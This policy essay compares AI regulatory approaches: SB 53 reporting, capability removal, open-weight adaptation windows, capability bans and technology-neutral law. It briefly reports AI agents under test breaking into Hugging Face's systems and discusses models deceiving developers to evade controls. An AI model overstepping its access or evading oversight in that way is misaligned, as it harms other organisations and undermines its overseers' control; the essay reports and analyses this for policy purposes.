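Computing thresholds are an awkward way to decide which models to cover. Caputo points out that developers now also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer when they answer. California and New York count computing used in later training but not computing used to answer questions, so their laws could cover one company's model and not another's equally capable one.

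### First results

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A California emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it themselves.

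*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not have applied. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until they have the information a report would provide.

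This is a serious failure, because SB 53 exists mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53's approach as an answer to much the same problem as Collingridge's dilemma. The state lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and checks it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on the law collecting reports when a model breaks into another company.

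The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 18 November the Governor of California announced recommendations for safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these would require legislation. Illinois already requires yearly independent audits.

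The EU has stronger powers but few results yet. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and that the office will normally start with technical discussions. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital, a testing company, notes that the requests concern laboratory security and are not findings that anyone broke the rules. In November Uuk reported that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

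### Removing a capability

Developers can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot cut cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the 33% its predecessor scored.

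Removal therefore reversed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, about a sixth. This is probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming. Removal should work better where an ability depends on particular material, such as the sexual images that developers can take out of an image model's training data.

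The lower score still understates what an attacker can do, because it is easy to try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in two tries about 96% of the time, more often than in one try with the unfiltered model. In practice, attempts are probably not independent, since a model that fails a task once may well fail it again.

A regulator should also choose carefully which figures to compare. The fall from 90.5% to 81% shows the effect of Moonshot's precaution, but the rise from 33% to 81% is closer to what changed for people who use its models. Neither comparison measures attacks. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now try to train the missing material back in. The precaution also makes the model slightly worse for people who want to find flaws in their own software.

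Removal is still worth doing when it takes so few resources, because it makes casual attacks harder. It should not excuse a developer from using other safeguards.

### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide, uncontrolled availability. It usually ends when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because anyone can download the model and no company can then switch the capability off.

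Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, on 3 December, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, so the gap may since have narrowed.

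In that time, software companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. How far they get depends on the number of weeks:

flaws left = flaws found − fixes per week × (weeks in window − weeks for users to install fixes)

Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 flaws, engineers fix 40 a week, and users take four weeks to install a fix. A window of 28 weeks leaves 40 flaws. A window of 13 weeks leaves 640. Engineers with 13 weeks should start with the most dangerous flaws, and a government could help by paying for more engineers.

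Developers can give defenders more time to prepare before attackers get the same capability by granting them access as soon as a model crosses a threshold in internal tests, instead of waiting for its release. Theft of the model's weights can end that lead overnight, so laboratory security is a sensible subject for the EU's first requests.

Lawmakers can't do much in three to seven months. Even the EU's ban on software that makes intimate images took more than eleven months. California's SB 53 has the state's technology department recommend updated definitions once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to act on them. So emergency powers have to exist before the capability appears. A shutdown order works only while the model is on its developer's computers.

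It is too late to restrict access to voice cloning, because the software runs on a laptop. Defences such as delayed bank transfers have to work against anyone who wants to clone a voice.

### Lists of forbidden traits

Threshold rules usually let a developer keep a model with a dangerous ability if the safeguards are good enough. Some lawmakers would rather ban certain models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

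Courts could apply a list of traits more easily than a ban on superintelligence alone. They could hear evidence about whether a model had a particular trait, but deciding when superintelligence had arrived would be as hard as deciding when general AI had.

The title of Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) states the main objection to banning models by capability. Capabilities come in degrees, and weak forms appear early. For example, a ban on any model that "can evade its developer's control" could cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a ban on AI that "can improve AI software" could cover ordinary coding assistants. The EU solved the same problem for image models by making legality depend partly on safeguards.

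Supporters could reply that if today's models already have the warning signs, Congress has more reason to act. The bill's pause on advanced development suggests that its sponsors want to affect current work. But withdrawing products that people already use is a much bigger step than preventing future ones, and needs its own justification. If the sponsors don't intend to withdraw existing products, they could attach a named test and a minimum score to each trait. Congress would then set the thresholds instead of developers.

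In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. California's recommendations would instead let the state cap it, and describe it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Recursive self-improvement is easier to define than superintelligence, but developers already use AI for much of their coding and some of their research, so a law would have to say how much human input is enough. Requiring a person to approve each new training run would achieve little if that person had as little time and information as an operator approving targets every 20 seconds.

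## Choosing between a capability rule and a general framework

Lawmakers can regulate a capability with its own statute, cover it in a general AI law, or rely on older law that never mentions AI. Legal scholars debated this choice long before chatbots, mostly over copyright and the internet, and much of the debate was about whether law should be technology-neutral.

### How specific a rule can be

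Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, use the example of a city that could ban AK-47s from a park, or all guns, or all weapons, or any activity that might hurt somebody. Each version covers more than the one before but is harder to apply. It is easy to tell whether a visitor is carrying an AK-47, but visitors and the warden could disagree about whether the broadest ban covers cricket.

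A rule can be specific about the tool and vague about the conduct, or the other way round. For example, a town in New York requires people who use leaf blowers to be courteous. A nighttime limit of 50 decibels sets an exact standard for any source of noise.

AI laws also mix these features. The EU's AI Act is general in that it covers hiring, policing and lifts, but technology-specific in that it does not apply to a manager who rejects applicants out of prejudice without using software. The EU ban on AI that makes intimate images covers only one kind of output but applies to any kind of AI system. A fraud statute applies regardless of the output or the technology. An argument for technology-neutral law is therefore not necessarily an argument for a general AI law.

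### The case for general and neutral rules

Supporters of technology-neutral rules say that they last longer. American copyright law protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so Congress didn't have to predict the internet in 1976 for the law to apply to it.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, raises four objections to technology-neutral laws, which Linford (2016) summarises in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*. First, Congress can't predict what it will cost to apply an old law to a new technology. Second, the limits of a broad law are unclear, and they stay unclear for longer because Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating. Third, judges apply the same words in different ways. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly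 because the systems had different designs. Fourth, extending old rights to a new business tends to protect the companies that already hold those rights.

Linford mostly agrees but doubts that specific wording would fix these faults. A court would have to compare each new device with several narrow categories instead of one broad rule, which would create more unclear boundaries to argue about.

Neutral wording can also depend on facts that later change. Property law once gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens", which caused little trouble until there were aeroplanes. Rules that make lorry drivers stop to sleep assume a human driver, which a self-driving lorry doesn't have. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, concludes that drafting technique alone can't keep a statute fair and effective as technology changes, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies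 have to do much of that work. This seems right, because a neutral law may stay in force for decades after its wording has stopped producing sensible results.

Neutral rules should also be harder to dodge. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which target recombinant DNA technology, a way of altering an organism by inserting chosen genetic material. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had commercially useful traits, and their risks may be as great or greater. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they obey the text of a rule while defeating its purpose.

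The crop example fits a little less neatly because lawmakers knew about mutagenesis and chose to leave that route open. Breeders had used it for decades before the EU wrote its rules, and the rules exempt its older forms because of their long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that newer forms did not qualify. The exemption still gave producers a reason to pick a method for its legal status rather than its safety.

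A capability rule can avoid most of this problem by specifying the result it regulates. A company can't escape the intimate-image ban by switching to a different kind of image model. Someone could still get around a voice rule that covers only AI by hiring a mimic, but good mimics are scarce, so leaving them out may weaken the law very little.

The third argument is that general law leaves fewer gaps. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that tort, contract, consumer and criminal law can already handle most of what new technology brings: "Fraud is still fraud." From the printing press to video games, Dickinson writes, people have admired an invention, then feared it, then legislated. In Dickinson's account, lawmakers can't learn enough about a technology that is still changing. Large companies care more about the details of a rule than scattered voters do, so they shape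 it. Agencies then leave the rule alone because the procedure for updating it is so burdensome. Dickinson would keep legal change "rare, modest, and general".

But a law can forbid a harm without preventing it. Voice-cloning fraud was illegal from the start, but that did not get the grandfather's money back. Crootof and Ard add that a broad law can block a better one, because legislators see that a law already covers the problem and don't want to reopen an old compromise. Dickinson's objections apply to the EU's AI Act at least as strongly as to a short capability rule. The Act is newer, longer and more dependent on technical standards, which gives companies more to lobby over.

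### The case for capability rules

A narrow rule can fit its subject closely. Crootof and Ard point out that motorcycles, cars and tractors have different safety problems, so separate rules for each work better than one rule for everything with a motor. Precision matters most in criminal law, where people need to know in advance what counts as a crime.

Precise rules go out of date by requiring things that no longer make sense. New York law still requires a seat for the operator in passenger elevators that serve the public, which was a humane rule when every elevator needed an operator.

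Narrow rules can also pass quickly because fewer people have a reason to object, which helps lobbyists as well as victims. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a separate category for companies like Uber and Lyft, with fewer duties than taxi firms had. Other governments soon copied it. Dickinson's worry about capture is most convincing for small rules that hardly anyone reads.

Specific rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a file carries a machine-readable mark much more easily than whether a company took reasonable care. Neutral wording moves decisions from the lawmaker to judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies themselves. Airbnb, for example, has invoked Section 230, which Congress passed to protect online speech, against local limits on short-term rentals.

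However, what is easy to measure may not be what causes harm. Wang and colleagues note that a threshold based on computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a small bot that spreads misinformation. This objection is much weaker for rules about outputs, because an output such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person is itself the harm, or very close to it.

### Three conditions for a technology-specific rule

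Wang and colleagues treat technology-specific rules as a last resort. They would accept one only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology's existence and configuration.
3. The benefits of the specific rule outweigh its harms.

They illustrate the first condition with nuclear power. Radioactive contamination is so hard to reverse that regulators control materials and plants in advance instead of waiting to punish leaks. Their example of the second is intimate images, which people can make instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. They suggest that filters on image generators might be justified, though they admit that existing filters have not fully worked. Face recognition illustrates the third, since supporters of a ban argue that its dangers far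 outweigh its security benefits.

Scam calls in cloned voices probably fail the first condition, because a delay on large bank transfers works whatever voice the caller used. The case for requiring a consent check in cloning tools is stronger, because the check may stop casual misusers, whom technology-neutral law can only punish afterwards.

The conditions are hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues want evidence that a harm is plausible, but they also say that catastrophes often have little or no historical data. They would still regulate in advance against AI that helps people make biological weapons. A regulator can't wait for attacks, so it has to rely on tests of what models can do.

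If a neutral law must "demonstrably" fail before anyone may write a specific one, people will have to be harmed first. That may be acceptable when a bank can refund the loss, but not when the harm is permanent.

### How specific a requirement should be

Whichever kind of law they choose, lawmakers have to decide how much detail to put in it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses this choice for the most advanced AI models. A regulator could require these models to be "safe and secure", or require developers to test them for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they age quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies unsure what to do.

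Their framework asks how specific a requirement should be at most, and then who should specify it. Asking for a maximum makes sense, because a regulator shouldn't prescribe more than it knows. Hospital translation shows the range:

| Requirement | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| Translations must be accurate | That errors harm patients |
| A qualified translator must check critical texts | That human review catches enough errors |
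| A named program must compare every dose with the original | That this program works, and will keep working, in every language |

The American health rule stops at the middle row, which is about as far as the evidence went in 2024.

A requirement can be exact without naming a technology. Crootof and Ard cite Rwanda's rules for civilian drones, which set a level of safety and let companies choose how to reach it. A rule for voice-cloning tools could set a maximum rate of unauthorised clones in a standard test and let companies choose how to meet it, whether by having speakers read random sentences, checking identities or using a better method.

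For advanced models, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards detailed rules over time. Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The last assumption may hold for OpenAI but not for a five-person company that sells a voice-cloning app, so small firms may need detailed rules from the start.

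The advice also works only if principles come with close supervision, because otherwise it amounts to trusting the developer. California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but an AI break-in at another company did not trigger its reporting duty.

### How long each rule took

Speed is one of the main claims for capability rules, so it is useful to compare how long some of these measures took.

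| Measure | Kind of measure | Trigger | In force | Elapsed time | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | New reading of an old law | Fake Biden calls, 21 January 2024 | 8 February 2024 | 18 days | A majority of five commissioners |
| EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | Capability rule added to a general law | Grok images, late December 2025 | 2 December 2026 | Just over 11 months | Parliament and Council |
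| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | General framework | Commission proposal, April 2021 | 2 December 2027, as now planned | More than six and a half years | Parliament and Council, with standards bodies writing the detail |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Proposed treaty on one capability | Decision to start talks, November 2013 | No binding rule | 13 years so far | Every party to the convention |

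The fastest and slowest rows both concern a single capability, so the type of rule can't explain the whole pattern.

How quickly a regulator can act depends partly on the powers it already has. The FCC needed 18 days to act because Congress had passed the law in 1991 and left the agency to interpret it. Its later proposal for new rules on AI calls has to go through the full rulemaking procedure and is apparently still unfinished.

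Political agreement also affects whether a capability rule passes. Hardly anyone defends undressing apps, so the ban on them met little resistance. Film studios, platforms and satirists want different things from the NO FAKES bill, another capability rule, and it has still not become law.

Then there are the vetoes. The weapons convention has 128 parties and works by consensus. Suppose each party is 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is

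0.99^128 ≈ 28%

With majority voting, the same text would pass almost every time. The figure is only an illustration, because real governments watch one another. The obstacle was each government's power to block an extension, not the convention's design. Crootof and Ard describe the convention as a framework that its drafters expected to extend regularly, and its parties have added five protocols.

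The choice of trigger also affects the result. The EU took more than seven years to ban undressing software, counting from the appearance of the DeepNude app in 2019. That is longer than the planned wait for the high-risk duties. The measures also differ in how much regulators must decide. The FCC told callers to get consent, while the EU has to settle how accurate a hiring tool should be.

A regulator can therefore use the table to judge what to expect from an agency with suitable powers, or from a body where every member has a veto. The table does not show that capability rules are faster than general frameworks. A fairer test would compare many laws from one legislature, all with similar support and similar opponents.

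The Carnegie Endowment suggests looking at the government as well as the technology. A general law needs a legislature that can amend it regularly, and separate rules need agencies that coordinate well enough to share tools. A country with a gridlocked parliament but capable regulators should probably pass one law, when it can, that gives those regulators broad powers and lets them write the narrow rules.

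### A procedure for choosing

The following questions turn these arguments into an order of work.

1. **How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?** If it is small or repairable, start with existing law and measure the results. If it is permanent, look for a rule that acts before the harm occurs.
2. **Does existing law reach it?** The law needs a remedy that arrives in time and a defendant somebody can find.
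3. **Can a drafter separate the harmful uses from the lawful ones?** If the output itself is harmful, a ban can work. If the same software has good uses, the ban needs a test of safeguards. If only the setting makes the output dangerous, set conditions on that setting.
4. **Who controls access?** If a few companies do, put duties on them. If anyone can run the software on a laptop, put duties on banks, phone companies and professional users. If the government is the user, the limits have to come from parliament or a treaty.
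5. **How long will the wording fit?** If the answer is a year or two, put the detail in a list that an agency can amend. Wording that should last for decades can go in the statute.

On the second question, Bennett Moses separates four problems that people often confuse: a need for a special law, uncertainty about how an old law applies, an old law that covers too much or too little, and an old law whose reason has disappeared. An official ruling may resolve uncertainty, an amendment can correct the coverage, and repeal is the remedy for a law whose reason has disappeared, such as the elevator seat rule. Only the first problem justifies a new capability rule.

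A capability rule makes more sense when the harm is severe, existing law doesn't cover it, a drafter can isolate it, and a known group controls access to the capability. Intimate images meet all four conditions. A general framework makes more sense when regulators keep finding the same fault in different fields.

The fifth question comes down to a subtraction, with both figures counted from the trigger:

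months of protection = months until the wording stops fitting − months until the rule is in force

Suppose a capability rule takes 11 months to pass and its wording fits the technology until month 36. It protects people for 25 months. A general law that takes 80 months to pass and fits until month 180 protects them for 100 months, but not during the first 80. Passing the capability rule first and renewing it until the general law takes effect would protect people from month 11 to month 180.

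### An example: translation in the speaker's own voice

Software can now translate a conversation as it happens, in the speaker's own voice. When a Polish builder calls a customer in Spain, for example, the customer can hear the builder speaking Spanish. This combines voice cloning with machine translation, and no law in the earlier examples was written for that combination.

| Question | Answer | What follows |
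|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low for holiday plans, high for medical consent or a police interview | Set conditions by use |
| Existing law | Fraud law covers scams, and American hospitals must already offer a qualified interpreter | Apply these first |
| Separability | Copying an absent person's voice is separable from ordinary use, but a translated scam call is not | Limit the product to the person speaking |
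| Access | Companies can control their own services, but not software that people run themselves | Bind providers without depending on them |
| Lifetime | Short for any rule that names this product | Write about copied voices and high-stakes speech |

The second row is complicated because it is unsettled whether the FCC's ruling covers software that alters a live speaker's voice. If it does, the builder's American equivalent might need consent before making an ordinary call. The FCC could settle the question by clarifying its ruling.

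The third row suggests requiring providers to ensure that their software produces speech only in the voice of whoever is talking. The software would have to keep checking throughout the call, or a fraudster could play a clip of the granddaughter to set the voice and then start talking himself. A general rule on voice cloning could include this requirement without mentioning translation.

Combining voice cloning with translation adds one new danger. Suppose a doctor says "do not take this with alcohol" and the software drops the "not". The patient will remember hearing the wrong advice in the doctor's own voice, and a recording of the call will appear to prove it. With a human interpreter, everyone can hear that somebody else chose the words. Hospitals, courts and the police should therefore have to keep the original speech alongside the translation, so that somebody can check the translation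 later.

That adds one requirement to rules those institutions already follow. A separate law on voice-preserving translation would fail Wang and colleagues' first condition, and its wording would not cover a product that changed the speaker's accent without translating anything.

### Combining a general law with fast, temporary rules

A general law can include a list of bans that officials can add to quickly. In the EU, the Commission can add to the high-risk list but not to the list of bans. Lawmakers could let the Commission impose a temporary ban that lapses after 18 months unless Parliament and the Council confirm it. The intimate-image ban took just over 11 months with a suitable bill already in progress, so 18 months is a reasonable allowance for a ban that needs a new bill.

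American drug law works in a similar way. The attorney general can place a new substance on the most restricted list for two years, with a possible third year, while officials gather evidence for a permanent decision. An executive body could use such a power carelessly, or under pressure from a company that wants a rival's product off the market. The expiry date limits the damage, and the law could also confine temporary bans to severe harms that existing law doesn't cover.

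An expiry date favours opponents of a rule, though, because the rule's supporters have to win the argument a second time. Crootof and Ard explain that whether the law starts out permissive or precautionary determines who has to campaign for change, and that small, well-organised groups campaign better than large, scattered ones. Cloning companies can hire lobbyists, but most victims of voice-cloning fraud can't. So a consent duty on cloning tools should have a compulsory review and stay in force in the meantime. A takedown law that mainly burdens satirists is a better candidate for automatic expiry, since satirists would struggle to get it repealed.

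A narrowly worded law can also expire in practice when people stop using the technology it covers. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Crootof and Ard cite, observes that a law about telephones stops applying when people move to the internet. Legislators don't have to guess in advance when the law should end, but its lapse isn't announced, so victims may find out only when they try to use it.

American copyright law already uses scheduled review. It forbids breaking the digital locks on films, software and other works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers which lawful uses the ban is blocking, and the ban is then suspended for those kinds of work for the next three years. Ginsburg told the Senate Judiciary Committee that two decades of these reviews had worked well on the whole. Crootof and Ard count exemptions for 14 classes of work but report that many scholars think the process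 serves the public poorly.

Ginsburg notes that the exemptions allow people to break a lock but leave in place the ban on supplying tools for doing so. A ban on voice cloning with an exemption for patients who have lost their speech would have the same defect unless the exemption also covered the people who supply the software.

Laws also need to set a consequence for missing a review deadline. The AI Act sets none, and the Commission's first yearly review of its lists came nine months late. A law could require the regulator to publish its incident data on the due date even if the review isn't ready, so that others could at least do their own.

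Some reviews should be triggered by an event instead of a date. Wang and colleagues mention a proposal by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and others to set out in advance which developments would lead to which policy responses. For voice-preserving translation, the event could be the release of a downloadable model that works as well as the commercial services. Providers' checks would then no longer stop a determined fraudster, and the regulator would have a fixed number of weeks to decide what banks and phone companies should do instead.
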